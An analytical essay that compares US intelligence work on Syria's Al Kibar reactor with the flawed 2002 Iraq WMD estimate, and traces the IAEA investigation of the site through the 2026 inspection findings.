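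However, American officials still sometimes treated concealment as evidence of guilt. The video in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* described Syria's efforts to hide the remains of the reactor as "inconsistent with peaceful nuclear intentions". But a government that had built a peaceful reactor without declaring it would also have had something to hide. One official made the more careful claim that Syria's behaviour after the strike certainly did not weaken the case for a weapons purpose, and the officials still had only low confidence in that case.

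### Separating evidence from assessment

At the same briefing, an official said that "previous experience" had taught the agencies to be more rigorous. He did not name Iraq, but he almost certainly meant it. He said the lesson was that "there's a difference between evidence and an assessment", and used it to explain why he could believe the reactor was for weapons and still have low confidence in that judgement.

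The Iraq estimate often blurred this difference. The WMD Commission calls one form of the mistake "layering", in which analysts build a new judgement on an older one and forget how uncertain the older one was. For example, in producing the estimate's figures for chemical weapons, analysts began with a stockpile they had inferred largely from gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old weapons and from its capacity to make new ones. They then judged that Iraq had added much of the stockpile in the past year, because satellite images seemed to show chemical weapons moving through ammunition depots.

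After the war, government imagery analysts concluded that the activity in the satellite images of the depots had nothing to do with chemical weapons. Much of the apparent increase in activity may also have come from the satellites photographing the depots more often, which the weapons analysts had not realised.

Layering also carried errors about one weapons programme into assessments of another. A senior analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports about biological weapons changed their minds, because they thought that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

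The estimate did contain warnings, but they were easy to miss. It stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before acknowledging, on page 13, that analysts knew even less about the programme than before the 1991 Gulf War. It attributed the claim about mobile plants to several sources, though nearly all the detail came from Curveball. Phrases such as "we assess" disappeared from the main findings when officials tried to make those findings match a paper for the public.

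The Senate Intelligence Committee reached a similar verdict in July 2004. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the committee found the main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying reports. Senator Rockefeller, quoted in *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004), separately complained that the analysts had failed to explain their uncertainty.

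In 2007 Hayden gave Bush a separate confidence level for each of four judgements, so the strong evidence for a reactor could not make the evidence for a weapons programme look stronger than it was. Confidence levels alone would not have been enough, because the Iraq estimate also had them. It gave its nuclear judgement only moderate confidence, but even that was too high, and few readers knew what the term meant.

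### What the policymakers wanted

Senators on the Intelligence Committee asked for the Iraq estimate in September 2002, as Congress prepared to debate the use of force, and the agencies produced it in about three weeks. The officers in charge of such estimates told the committee's staff that they would ideally have three months. The WMD Commission thought the rush had not changed the main judgements, but the agencies had time for only one long meeting to settle their disagreements.

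In 2007 most of Bush's advisers did not want another war. According to Makovsky, Defence Secretary Gates said, half jokingly, that "every Administration gets one preëmptive war against a Muslim country" and that this one had already had its war. Bush also told Olmert that if the United States attacked, he would have to tell Congress that the intelligence had come from Israel. After Iraq, he had good reason to expect hard questions about that intelligence.

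Whether political pressure distorted the Iraq estimate is still disputed, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) explains. The WMD Commission found no analyst who had changed a judgement under pressure. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the shift between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. After the commission reported, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) said it was still impossible to tell whether too much White House pressure had caused the failure.

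Robert Jervis, a political scientist who wrote a book on intelligence failures, thinks politics explains little of why the 2002 Iraq assessment failed. His main argument, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, is that if pressure had shaped the assessments, they should have moved towards what the administration wanted, yet the CIA never accepted its claims of a link between Saddam Hussein and terrorism.

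This is good evidence that the CIA did not simply write what it was told to, but weaker evidence against a subtler influence. Most analysts already believed that Iraq had banned weapons, so they had much less reason to resist pressure on that subject than on terrorism. Some told the WMD Commission that the approaching war had led them to assume the worst, because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. A Department of Energy analyst denied that there had been any political pressure, but admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

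A president who does not want to act can distort intelligence too, because he may welcome a low-confidence judgment as readily as a president who wants a war welcomes a high-confidence one. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that disputes over the estimates on Iran convinced some observers that the agencies were deliberately trying to constrain policy. Woodward's account of Hayden's briefing raises the same suspicion about Al Kibar. The danger of such distortion was limited in 2007 because Cheney was pressing for a strike and would probably have noticed if the CIA had played down the evidence for a reactor.

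### Better methods or better evidence

The comparison so far favours the analysts of 2007, but they also had much better evidence. The Senate Intelligence Committee warned that an analyst can be completely wrong after meticulous work or completely right after careless work, so the 2007 analysts' correct answer is weak evidence that their method was good.

The photographs probably mattered more than the analysts' care. If the Mossad had stolen the same photographs in 2002 and shown them to the analysts who misread the aluminium tubes, those analysts would very probably have called the building a reactor, because they were, if anything, too ready to see weapons programmes. Without the photographs, the careful analysts of 2007 would have had only an odd building that American agencies had already failed to identify and, from the spring, a set of cooling pipes. That would probably not have been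 enough to make them sure.

Jeffrey Lewis takes a similar view in his podcast with Aaron Stein. Just after the strike, Lewis doubted that the building was a reactor because he thought satellite pictures could not settle the question without pictures of the inside. He still thinks they could not, although the building turned out to be a reactor. He adds that people's reasons can be good or bad whether or not their conclusion is right. He thinks the American agencies had missed the reactor until Israel told them about it.

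The photographs probably mattered more than the analysts' methods in establishing that Al Kibar was a reactor, but the methods mattered more in judging whether Syria had a weapons programme. In 2002 analysts reasoned that Iraq was probably rebuilding its nuclear programme because its tubes could be used in centrifuges and it had a history of secret nuclear work. Similar reasoning in 2007 could easily have led analysts to tell Bush, with medium or high confidence, that Syria had a weapons programme. The evidence better supported Hayden's low confidence, but later events have not shown whether Syria wanted a bomb, so it is still unknown whether the more cautious method gave a more accurate answer.

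Jervis doubts that better methods would have changed much in Iraq either. According to the Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of his book, he thinks the agencies' real failure was presenting their conclusions with such certainty. He also doubts that they would have substantially revised their analysis if policymakers had asked harder questions.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why he may be right. Suppose Iraq's history of making banned weapons and lying about them gave odds of 4 to 1 that it still had some active programme. The tubes had a likelihood ratio of about 1. So did Curveball's reports, if he would have told the same story whether or not it was true. Careful analysts would have stayed at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Analysts who mistakenly gave each item a ratio of 5 would have reached 100 to 1, or 99 per cent. With good methods, the analysts would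 have been much less certain, but they would still have told Bush that Iraq probably had a banned programme.

The WMD Commission partly agrees. It accepted that the suspicion was reasonable but said that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know. More candour might have mattered a great deal. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reports that Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, acknowledged that Congress might not have authorised force if it had received correct information. In 2007, Bush decided not to attack the Syrian reactor partly because of the words "low confidence" in the agencies' assessment.

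The Al Kibar assessment depended far more on evidence than the Iraq assessment did. Analysts had little reason to expect a secret Syrian reactor before they began to receive reports about North Koreans, so only strong evidence could make them confident that one existed. In Iraq, they already almost believed their conclusion, and weak evidence was enough to make them feel sure of it.

### How lucky was the theft?

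The National Interest's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* credits the discovery to more than two decades of American and Israeli intelligence work on Syria's weapons programmes. The Mossad's success was more than luck, since Israeli military intelligence had suspected a reactor before the theft, and the Mossad went after Othman because he was likely to know about one. But until the theft, that intelligence work had not shown anyone what was in the building.

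An intelligence service can also improve its odds by trying more often. If an operation of this kind succeeds one time in ten, the chance that at least one of ten attempts will work is about 65 per cent. The Mossad had failed several times elsewhere, so although it was lucky to find the photographs in Vienna that week, it needed less luck to find something valuable eventually.

Bowen and colleagues count Syria among several intelligence successes that the controversy over Iraq has overshadowed, but they do not expect many more. The studies they introduce, of countries including India, Iran and North Korea, suggest that American intelligence has more often been wrong than right in predicting when a country might develop a nuclear capability. Given that record, one success is weak evidence that the agencies had learned to assess nuclear programmes reliably.

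### What two cases cannot show

The most important difference between the cases may be that Syria had a reactor and Iraq had no active nuclear programme. Even a careless analyst who saw weapons programmes everywhere would have been right about Syria. To judge the methods properly, one would also want to know how the careful analysts of 2007 would have assessed a country with no such programme.

Showing that Iraq had no weapons would have been harder than showing that Syria had a reactor, because one good photograph can reveal a reactor but photographs cannot rule out a hidden one anywhere in a country. The WMD Commission thought doubts would have remained even if American intelligence had recruited one of the few Iraqis who knew that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons.

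An earlier assessment of Iraq shows a risk of the cautious approach. In November 1990, American analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, so they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had a large secret programme and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. They had let the lack of evidence reassure them too much. Policymakers could have made the same mistake about Syria if they had taken analysts' low confidence in a weapons programme to mean that there probably wasn't one.

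The mistake of 1990 also helps to explain the opposite mistake in 2002. Analysts remembered that Iraq had fooled them and were determined not to be fooled again. They too believed they were learning from experience. The official who spoke of previous experience in 2008 described a better lesson, but agencies that have recently raised a false alarm may also become too slow to warn of a real threat.

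In one respect, the Iraq estimate received more outside scrutiny than the Al Kibar assessment. Analysts at the State Department and the Department of Energy rejected the CIA's view of the tubes, and their dissent appeared in the estimate. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in the autumn of 2002, agreed that the tubes were probably for rockets, and later exposed the Niger forgeries. Policymakers had access to better answers, but most did not act on them.

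For Al Kibar, Bush limited access so tightly that the CIA controlled most of the work. The official at the briefing said the whole intelligence community had contributed and the restrictions had worked. The restrictions prevented a leak, but they also meant that few people could look for mistakes. The red team and a handful of outside experts had to do the checking that rival agencies and international inspectors had done in Iraq. Almost nobody else could examine the photographs until April 2008, more than seven months after Israel destroyed the building.

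## September 2007 to 2011: concealment, public doubt and the first inspection

Syria had more than seven months before the photographs became public, and it spent the first seven weeks removing the ruins. In February 2008 the American journalist Seymour Hersh described in *What Did Israel Bomb in Syria* how Syria's public account of the raid kept changing. A military spokesman first said that Israeli aircraft had dropped some munitions on an unpopulated area. A few days later the foreign minister said the raid had caused no damage. On 1 October Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an "unused military building". By April 2008, according to Crail, he was calling it "a military site under construction".

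At the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, officials said workers had covered the wreckage with tarpaulins and cleared it at night. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) largely supports their account. Satellite images from a member state showed Syrians covering parts of the ruin and removing a significant share of the equipment before burying the rest. Syria told inspectors that it had removed equipment that still worked.

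On 10 October 2007 Syria destroyed what was left of the building in what a White House official, quoted by VOA, called a "massive controlled demolition". For a few weeks, the bombing and the demolition let satellites see past the false roof and walls that had disguised the building. The demolition exposed concrete structures in the positions shown in the CIA's computer model. In images taken shortly after the strike, the IAEA later recognised a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, shielded rooms for heat exchangers and a pond for spent fuel.

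Workers then poured sand from a nearby hill into the cavity, as Chaim Braun of Stanford University wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 2011. The first commercial satellite picture the IAEA could obtain after the strike dates from 24 October, when the site was already level ground. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Construction at Syrian Site* (2008) includes a picture from 9 January 2008 that shows a new building going up there.

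### How much the clean-up showed

Any government that had lost a secret building would have had reasons to clear the site. Syria had a chemical arsenal and was building missiles with North Korean help, and it would not have wanted inspectors near either. Suppose there was a 95% chance that Syria would bury the remains of a reactor, and a 60% chance that it would bury those of a secret missile or chemical plant. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, so the burial was weak evidence for a reactor. It was even weaker evidence that the reactor was meant for nuclear weapons, since Syria would have been almost as keen to hide an undeclared peaceful one.

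Syria's changes to the site's water pipes and its false account of the pumps were more informative than the burial. Before the strike, pipes carried river water to the building, and another pipe returned it to the Euphrates downstream. Afterwards, workers removed parts of the return pipe and laid a large new pipe from the pumps to a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometres away. Syria then told the IAEA that the pumps were there to supply the plant, although they had not done so before the strike. Reusing the pumps would have been sensible whatever the building was, but that doesn't explain why Syria misstated their original purpose.

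The other action was to cancel deliveries of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at stopping radiation. Syria's Atomic Energy Commission had bought large quantities between 2002 and 2006, and cancelled the remaining deliveries after the strike. It said the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. Hospitals would presumably still have needed the rest after the strike. But Kelley, a former senior IAEA inspector, points out that none of the concrete sampled at Al Kibar contained barite. The IAEA said only that it could not exclude a nuclear use.

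Syria's refusal to let inspectors return was also suspicious, but it could have been innocent. Its ambassador in Washington, Imad Moustapha, told Hersh that if inspectors found nothing, Israel would bomb another site and Syria would have to open that one too. The IAEA partly addressed this concern by repeatedly offering to protect military secrets during a visit. If the destroyed building had been for missiles, Syria could have shown inspectors the debris under such an arrangement, so its continued refusal was some evidence that the building had been a reactor.

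### Judging a box from above

Albright and Brannan (2007) published the first detailed public analysis, *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*. They had searched commercial satellite images of the Euphrates and found a tall square building about 780 metres from the river, with a pumping station on the bank. They wrote that the building "may house a reactor". It was about as long and wide as the reactor building at Yongbyon.

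Their analysis was less independent than it looked, because it and the Washington Post's reporting relied partly on the same officials. Albright told Hersh that he had waited to publish until the Post's government sources confirmed that this was the building Israel had bombed. He had also met Israeli officials, who ruled out a missile, chemical or radar site, which left him with a nuclear one. The Post reported that the site had the signature of a reactor, so to readers the newspaper and the research institute seemed to corroborate each other.

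Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told Hersh that his experts had studied the satellite imagery and thought the building was unlikely to be a nuclear facility. A diplomat in Vienna said that "a square building is a square building". Joseph Cirincione, an American nuclear policy specialist, argued that Syria lacked the technology, industry and money for a weapons programme. This was a fair description of Syria on its own, but it left out the possibility of a foreign supplier.

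Jeffrey Lewis thought the building was too low to hold a reactor the size of Yongbyon's and still leave room above to pull out the control rods, and he saw no sign of major underground construction. He recalled in his podcast with Aaron Stein that he had also noticed American officials would speak of a "nuclear facility" but never of a reactor. In a blog post, Lewis (2007) suspected that the White House had kept the Israeli intelligence from most analysts because it knew they would reject it. He was wrong about that, since CIA analysts had examined the material for months and accepted it.

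Hersh went further than Lewis, writing that current and former officials had repeatedly told him during three months of reporting that they knew of no solid evidence for a Syrian nuclear weapons programme. A former senior intelligence official with access to current intelligence told him there was no proof of a reactor from intercepts, agents or satellites. Bush's tight restrictions probably explain much of this, because many people who would normally have known about such evidence had never seen the photographs. In Israel, by contrast, most of the officials and officers who spoke to Hersh insisted that their country's intelligence had been accurate.

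Some of Hersh's reporting has held up well. Newspapers had linked the raid to the Al Hamed, a ship that reached Syria three days earlier, supposedly carrying nuclear equipment from North Korea. Hersh checked shipping records and found that the ship had apparently not passed through the Suez Canal since at least 1998. He also recalled a false alarm in 1998, when American satellites photographed a large underground project at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. Officials heard that it was nuclear "without a doubt", partly because intercepts connected the construction brigade to Yongbyon, but inspectors eventually found a series of empty tunnels.

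Hersh's Syrian sources gave him several incompatible explanations for the building: an abandoned military site, a store for fertiliser and water pumps, a future chemical weapons plant and a missile factory. He concluded that whatever Syria was building had much to do with its military relationship with North Korea and apparently nothing to do with reactors. Two of these sources supported part of the American case by telling him that North Koreans had been working at the site, though they denied the rest of it.

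### Why Lewis changed his mind

Before April 2008, Lewis had said repeatedly that only pictures of the inside of the building could settle the matter. When newspapers reported that the CIA would show Congress such pictures, he began his comment with "Well, finally, some evidence." The photographs showed the reactor vessel, and Lewis accepted that they settled the matter. He recalled in the Stein and Lewis podcast that Hersh was annoyed with him for accepting them.

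A missile plant and a reactor could both look like a large box from above, so the satellite pictures did little to distinguish between them. The photographs were much stronger evidence of a reactor because they showed a reactor vessel, which a missile plant would not have contained.

Lewis no longer doubted that Al Kibar was a reactor, but he did not accept everything the officials said. In Arms Control Wonk's *Just How Big Was Al Kibar Again?* (2008), he wrote that he and several other specialists saw significant differences between the tops of the Al Kibar and Yongbyon reactor cores. He thought Al Kibar might have been quite a bit smaller than Yongbyon.

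A second report by Albright and Brannan, in May 2008, explained why the building had misled people. They wrote that Syria's engineers had gone to "astonishing lengths" to hide the cooling, ventilation and power lines (*Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts*, 2008). The engineers had also made the main building look small and shallow. Arms Control Wonk's *Syria's Short Stack* (2008) credited the report with explaining the missing stack and cooling tower.

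### The inspectors' visit and the uranium particles

The United States gave its information to the IAEA on 24 April 2008, the day it briefed reporters. ElBaradei complained that the agency should have had it before Israel bombed the building. On 2 May the agency asked to visit Al Kibar and three other places that member states had linked to it. Syria agreed only to the Al Kibar visit. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008), satellite images of the other three showed landscaping and the removal of large containers soon after the request.

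Inspectors visited Al Kibar for one day, on 23 June 2008. Syria let them into every building still standing but gave them no documents about the one Israel had destroyed. It argued that this building could not have been a reactor because the area lacked reliable electricity and treated water, and the country had too few trained people. But the inspectors saw the river pumps running and found enough electrical capacity to drive them.

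They also took environmental samples, which pick up traces of material too small to see. Laboratories found graphite, stainless steel and what the agency called a significant number of natural uranium particles. Soil commonly contains some uranium, but these particles had been chemically processed. The Arms Control Association reported that a senior UN official said "that kind of material should not be there". He added that the particles were so small that their exact composition was hard to determine.

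Syria replied in November that the uranium must have come from the Israeli missiles. It also objected that one sample contained three particles, while four others taken within 30 metres of it contained none.

By February 2009 further analysis at several laboratories had found more particles. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2009) gave Syria's explanation a "low probability", because the particles' mix of isotopes, chemical composition and shape did not fit uranium munitions. Such munitions normally use depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than the natural uranium in the samples. The agency also asked Israel, which answered only that it "could not have been the source", but Israel would probably have said this whether or not it was true.

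The particles did not fully fit the American account either, since the Americans had said that no nuclear material had yet entered the reactor. They may have come from fuel that Syria was preparing nearby, or from the clothes or tools of people who handled uranium elsewhere. The particles were good evidence of nuclear work but much weaker evidence of a reactor.

Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, raised a more serious doubt in 2015. A former inspector had told him that the processed uranium was found on a single unauthorised swipe. A senior colleague had supposedly wiped a surface in a men's room at the site and carried the swipe away in his pocket, and only one country's laboratory had analysed it. If so, the colleague could have contaminated the swipe himself. OpEdNews describes a similar account, in which the sample came from a changing room and Kelley thought contamination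 from an inspector's clothing was a very likely explanation.

This story conflicts with the IAEA's statement that a number of laboratories had found the particles. Jenkins heard it from one unnamed person, and the agency has not published the laboratory records that would settle the question. The 2008 particles are weak evidence to anyone who finds the story plausible. The broader case now depends less on them, because samples the agency took in 2024 at a related site also contained processed uranium, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025).

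The agency did accept Syrian explanations when it could check them. It also found undeclared uranium particles at Syria's small research reactor near Damascus. Syria changed its account of those particles more than once, but in April 2011 it let inspectors take samples at a plant in Homs, which it said was the source of the uranium. The results were consistent with Syria's latest account, and the IAEA returned the matter to routine inspection.

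### "Very likely" a reactor

In November 2008 the IAEA said that it could not rule out a non-nuclear use for the building. On 24 May 2011, under a new director general, Yukiya Amano, it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

| Subject | What the IAEA concluded | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the building | Comparable to the Yongbyon reactor building, counting a considerable part below ground | Commercial satellite images, 2001 to 2007 |
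| Interior | A hall, radiation shield, containment structure, heat exchanger rooms and fuel pond, all of which a reactor would need | Images from two member states and a radar image that the agency bought |
| Reactor core | An estimated 843 fuel channels and 79 access ports, with a power of 25 megawatts of heat or more | All available information, including the photographs released in April 2008 |
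| Cooling water | Enough for 25 megawatts, with a pipe returning the water to the river | Satellite images and the 2008 visit |
| Electricity | Possibly enough for a reactor, from buried high-voltage equipment | The 2008 visit |
| Location | Stable ground, few inhabitants and a river nearby | Seismological and geological data |
| Samples | A connection to nuclear activities | The 2008 samples |
| Syria's explanation | Missile assembly, storage or launching was unlikely | The building's layout, materials and openings, and its water supply |

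The cooling water was probably the best evidence the agency had gathered itself. A missile building would not need that much water, and inspectors had seen the pumps. The location was much weaker evidence, because many places along the Euphrates have stable ground and few people. However, the data included a 1994 seismological study by Syria's Atomic Energy Commission that was centred on the site. That would be an odd coincidence for a missile store, but the agency did not say why the commission had done the study.

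The graphite particles were too small for the laboratories to measure their purity, and the types of steel also had non-nuclear uses, so neither finding could have made it much more or less likely that the building was a reactor.

The IAEA explained its wording in a footnote. It said it has never been possible to obtain absolute proof that a state is keeping or breaking its safeguards agreement, so the agency has to draw reasonable inferences from all the information it has. Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, reports that the agency's experts were virtually certain and that cautious lawyers had added "very likely". The agency did not judge why Syria wanted the plutonium.

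### Yousry Abushady's objections

The most detailed argument that the site was not a reactor came from Yousry Abushady, an Egyptian nuclear engineer at the IAEA. He had led the agency's inspections in North Korea from 1999 to 2003 and visited the country 15 times. Two days after the CIA released its video, he sent his superiors a memorandum disputing it. The journalist Gareth Porter set out Abushady's case in 2017 in *Israel's Ploy Selling a Syrian Nuke Strike*.

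Abushady put the Yongbyon building's height at 50 metres and Al Kibar's at little more than a third of that. James Acton, a physicist, replied in Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Official Disputes The Box* (2009) that the 50 metres might include Yongbyon's stack, and that the part of Al Kibar below ground had to be added. Abushady's memorandum had assumed no underground construction. The IAEA found a good deal of it, which greatly weakens Abushady's objection about height.

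Abushady also asked how a gas-cooled reactor could work in a desert without a cooling tower. The IAEA answered that some known reactors of this type have none, and that Al Kibar could send its hot water back to the Euphrates. He doubted that the river pumps could push water a kilometre and then through the heat exchangers. But there was a second set of pumps near the building, which the inspectors also saw working.

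Kelley had a better objection to the cooling system. River water carries silt that could clog the heat exchangers, and the river pumps stood about 60 metres below the building, so a power cut would stop the flow. He thought the main supply must have come from the treatment plant in the desert, which had settling ponds and stood higher than the building. An underground cistern at Al Kibar, which Lewis mentions in the podcast, may have held some water in reserve. Kelley was disputing the source of the water, and he accepted that the building might have been a reactor.

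According to Abushady, all 29 reactors of this type, including Yongbyon's, kept their spent fuel in a separate building because the magnesium cladding reacts with moisture. The IAEA said that the position of the spent-fuel pond varied among known reactors, and that Al Kibar fell within the range. This contradicts Abushady's claim, but the agency named no examples. Even if Abushady was right, a builder who wanted a small, inconspicuous site might have changed the usual layout. That would also explain why Al Kibar lacked the 20 or so supporting buildings he counted at Yongbyon.

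Two of his objections concerned the photographs. He said that water pipes on the steel liner made no sense in a reactor cooled by carbon dioxide, but the officials had said that this water would protect the surrounding concrete, not cool the fuel. He also counted 52 openings in the photograph of the vessel's top, against 97 at Yongbyon. The IAEA estimated that there were 79, and his count may have been lower because the photograph did not show them all. Either number undermines the press claim that the two reactors were virtually identical, but does not show that the vessel belonged to something other than a reactor.

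The graphite evidence is harder to explain. Behrad Nakhai, a nuclear engineer formerly at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Porter that bombing a graphite-moderated reactor would have scattered hundreds of tonnes of graphite and made a complete clean-up impossible. He also believed that laboratories could determine the purity of the graphite particles. Kelley wrote that the particles were not reactor-grade, but in the passage he quoted, the IAEA said only that they were too small to tell whether they were.

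Syria may have removed most of the graphite and buried the rest in the nine months before inspectors arrived, and they had only one day at the site. Workers may also not have installed the graphite yet, which would explain why the public photographs don't show any. But that is hard to reconcile with the American view that the reactor was within weeks or months of starting. The scarcity of graphite makes a reactor somewhat less likely, but the photographs and the cooling system are much stronger evidence that there was one.

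Porter added that neither Syria nor North Korea had a working plant to make the fuel. That was a reasonable point in 2017, but in 2026 the IAEA listed a fuel fabrication plant among the former government's undeclared facilities (al-bab, *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities*, 2026).

Abushady argued instead that the building had been a missile store and launching position. He said that Ibrahim Othman had confirmed this to him privately in 2015 and told him that Syria had abandoned the building in 2002. Porter concluded that Syria had tricked Israel into bombing an empty decoy, and that Israel had tricked the United States into believing it was a reactor.

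Othman was a poor witness because he ran the organisation accused of building the reactor. Satellite images contradict his date, since they show construction continuing until August 2007. Porter's theory also has to explain why Syria would have supplied an abandoned missile store with enough cooling water for a 25-megawatt reactor.

### How independent the IAEA's conclusion was

The IAEA would probably not have reached its conclusion without American intelligence. It had looked at satellite images of the site in October 2007 and found them inconclusive. In 2008 the United States told it what kind of reactor to look for, how powerful it was and who had helped to build it. Knowing what it was expected to find may have made the IAEA too ready to recognise a reactor in the bombed ruin. Abushady thought that what the IAEA took for the remains of a cylindrical radiation shield were those of a missile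 silo.

According to Hibbs, Amano evaluated the American intelligence first and then looked for public data to support it. The agency relied most heavily on other governments for information about the inside of the building, because it could not buy high-resolution images from the weeks between the strike and the burial. Five states apparently contributed pictures, according to Arms Control Wonk, which makes a forgery by any one of them less likely. The radar image provided a further, coarse check.

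The IAEA's evidence on the pumps, the pipes and the uranium came from sources other than American intelligence, as did the commercial images of the building. Without the CIA's photographs, this evidence would still have shown that Syria had built something that needed as much cooling as a reactor and had lied about its water supply, but it would not have shown a reactor vessel. The IAEA's conclusion therefore added real support to the American one, but less than a wholly separate investigation would have.

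### The Board's vote

Amano could have demanded a special inspection, which the IAEA may request when a state's ordinary cooperation is not enough. Gregory Schulte, the American ambassador to the agency until 2009, urged him to do so in *Uncovering Syria's Covert Reactor* (2010), and Washington also pressed for one. Braun suggests that the agency held back because finding little would have devalued special inspections as a tool, and because finding incriminating evidence might have upset Syrian politics and early peace talks with Israel.

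On 9 June 2011 the IAEA's Board of Governors instead found Syria in non-compliance for building an undeclared reactor and withholding its design. The resolution passed by nearly three to one. Six members, including Russia and China, voted against it, and 11 of the 35 abstained. Among the Arab members, the United Arab Emirates voted in favour, while Jordan and Tunisia abstained.

Some developing countries objected that "very likely" was too weak a basis for such a finding. According to Hibbs, ambassadors from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, saw most of the abstentions as a vote of no confidence in Amano and the agency's safeguards. Hibbs thought many delegations had let politics outweigh the technical question. Jenkins objected on legal grounds that the finding assumed Syria had agreed to declare new facilities at the design stage, which the IAEA had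 not explicitly shown. However, the agency did cite that rule as part of Syria's arrangements, and Crail notes that the Board had adopted the requirement in 1992.

The Board referred Syria to the UN Security Council, where Russian and Chinese opposition made action unlikely. Syria had still not let inspectors into the three related sites, and the IAEA said it could not assess what they were for.

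## 2012 to 2026: what access to Syria's sites confirmed

For more than a decade after the Board's 2011 vote, the IAEA learned almost nothing new about Al Kibar. Syria kept inspectors away from the site and from the three other places the agency had linked to it, while civil war spread. In a US statement to the Board, *IAEA BoG* (2020), the diplomat Leslie Hayden noted that the agency had reaffirmed its 2011 assessment for the ninth straight year.

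In 2024, while Bashar al-Assad still ruled, Syria let inspectors take samples at three locations that the IAEA suspected of serving the reactor. Grossi (2025) reported in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that laboratories had found a significant number of natural uranium particles in samples from one of the three, and that the uranium had been chemically processed. Some particles were consistent with converting yellowcake to uranium oxide, the first step in fuel fabrication. That step can also lead to enrichment, so the particles showed that someone had worked on uranium there, but not that the work was for Al Kibar.

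Some later accounts, including Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026), say that these samples came from Al Kibar. This is probably a mistake, because Grossi said in September 2025 that the agency was still planning to go there. *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* (2026), by Stricker and Sharawi of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, identifies the site with the particles as Marj as-Sultan.

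Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised Grossi unrestricted access to four locations, including Al Kibar, as Kroepke (2025) reported in *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites*. Sharaa's officials told the agency they had no information that might explain the particles, according to Report.az's *IAEA finds uranium traces in Syria linked to site bombed by Israel*. They may well have been telling the truth, since a former director at Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre recalled, in an interview quoted by Al Majalla, that staff went to the reactor for specific tasks and learned nothing outside their own fields.

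### The letter of 17 July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the IAEA about another site, which it had never declared. It invited inspectors to verify the site and "any nuclear material to be potentially found" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). A month later the foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said Syria had made the declaration "of our own free will" (AFP's *UN atomic watchdog says found tons of nuclear material at Syria site*, 2026).

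In Axios' *Scoop*, published on 10 August, American and Israeli officials described greater pressure on Syria. They said Israel had been watching Site 99 for two years and had bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell. Israel later threatened to bomb it again if the nuclear material stayed there. When the Americans raised the matter, Syrian officials said they had not known of any such material. Syria apparently learned of the uranium from governments that wanted it removed, though it may still have chosen freely to tell the IAEA.

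Site 99 is very probably the store that Syria declared. The officials dated an agreement between Syria and the IAEA to about three weeks before the article, within days of the letter. According to Liechtenstein, Grossi also told reporters that his inspectors had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material. The site's bombed entrances could explain this, though Assad's officials may have built the walls to hide the material. However, an American official told Axios that the material included yellowcake, whereas the inspectors reported uranium metal. The official may have been mistaken or describing only part of the contents.

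The IAEA has not named the place. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) puts it outside Damascus, far from Al Kibar. Grossi went there during his visit of 17 and 18 August, found scattered boxes, and spoke of "a few tons" of material. His inspectors later did a full inventory and counted about 73 tonnes.

### What the inspectors found

The IAEA sent its findings to member states in a confidential report on 1 September. Journalists who saw it described the main points, among them Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, and Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*.

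| Place | What the IAEA reported |
|---|---|
| Al Kibar | A gas-cooled graphite-moderated reactor under construction, with newly excavated cooling works "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor" |
| The undeclared store | About 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal: 55 tonnes in fuel rods with cladding, the rest scrap and waste |
| First related location | A fuel fabrication plant, which made the reactor's fuel |
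| Second related location | Temporary storage of construction material |
| Third related location | Temporary storage of material on its way to or from Al Kibar, and "planned reprocessing activities" |
| Two locations that inspectors visited on 19 August | No nuclear material or equipment; sample results still to come |

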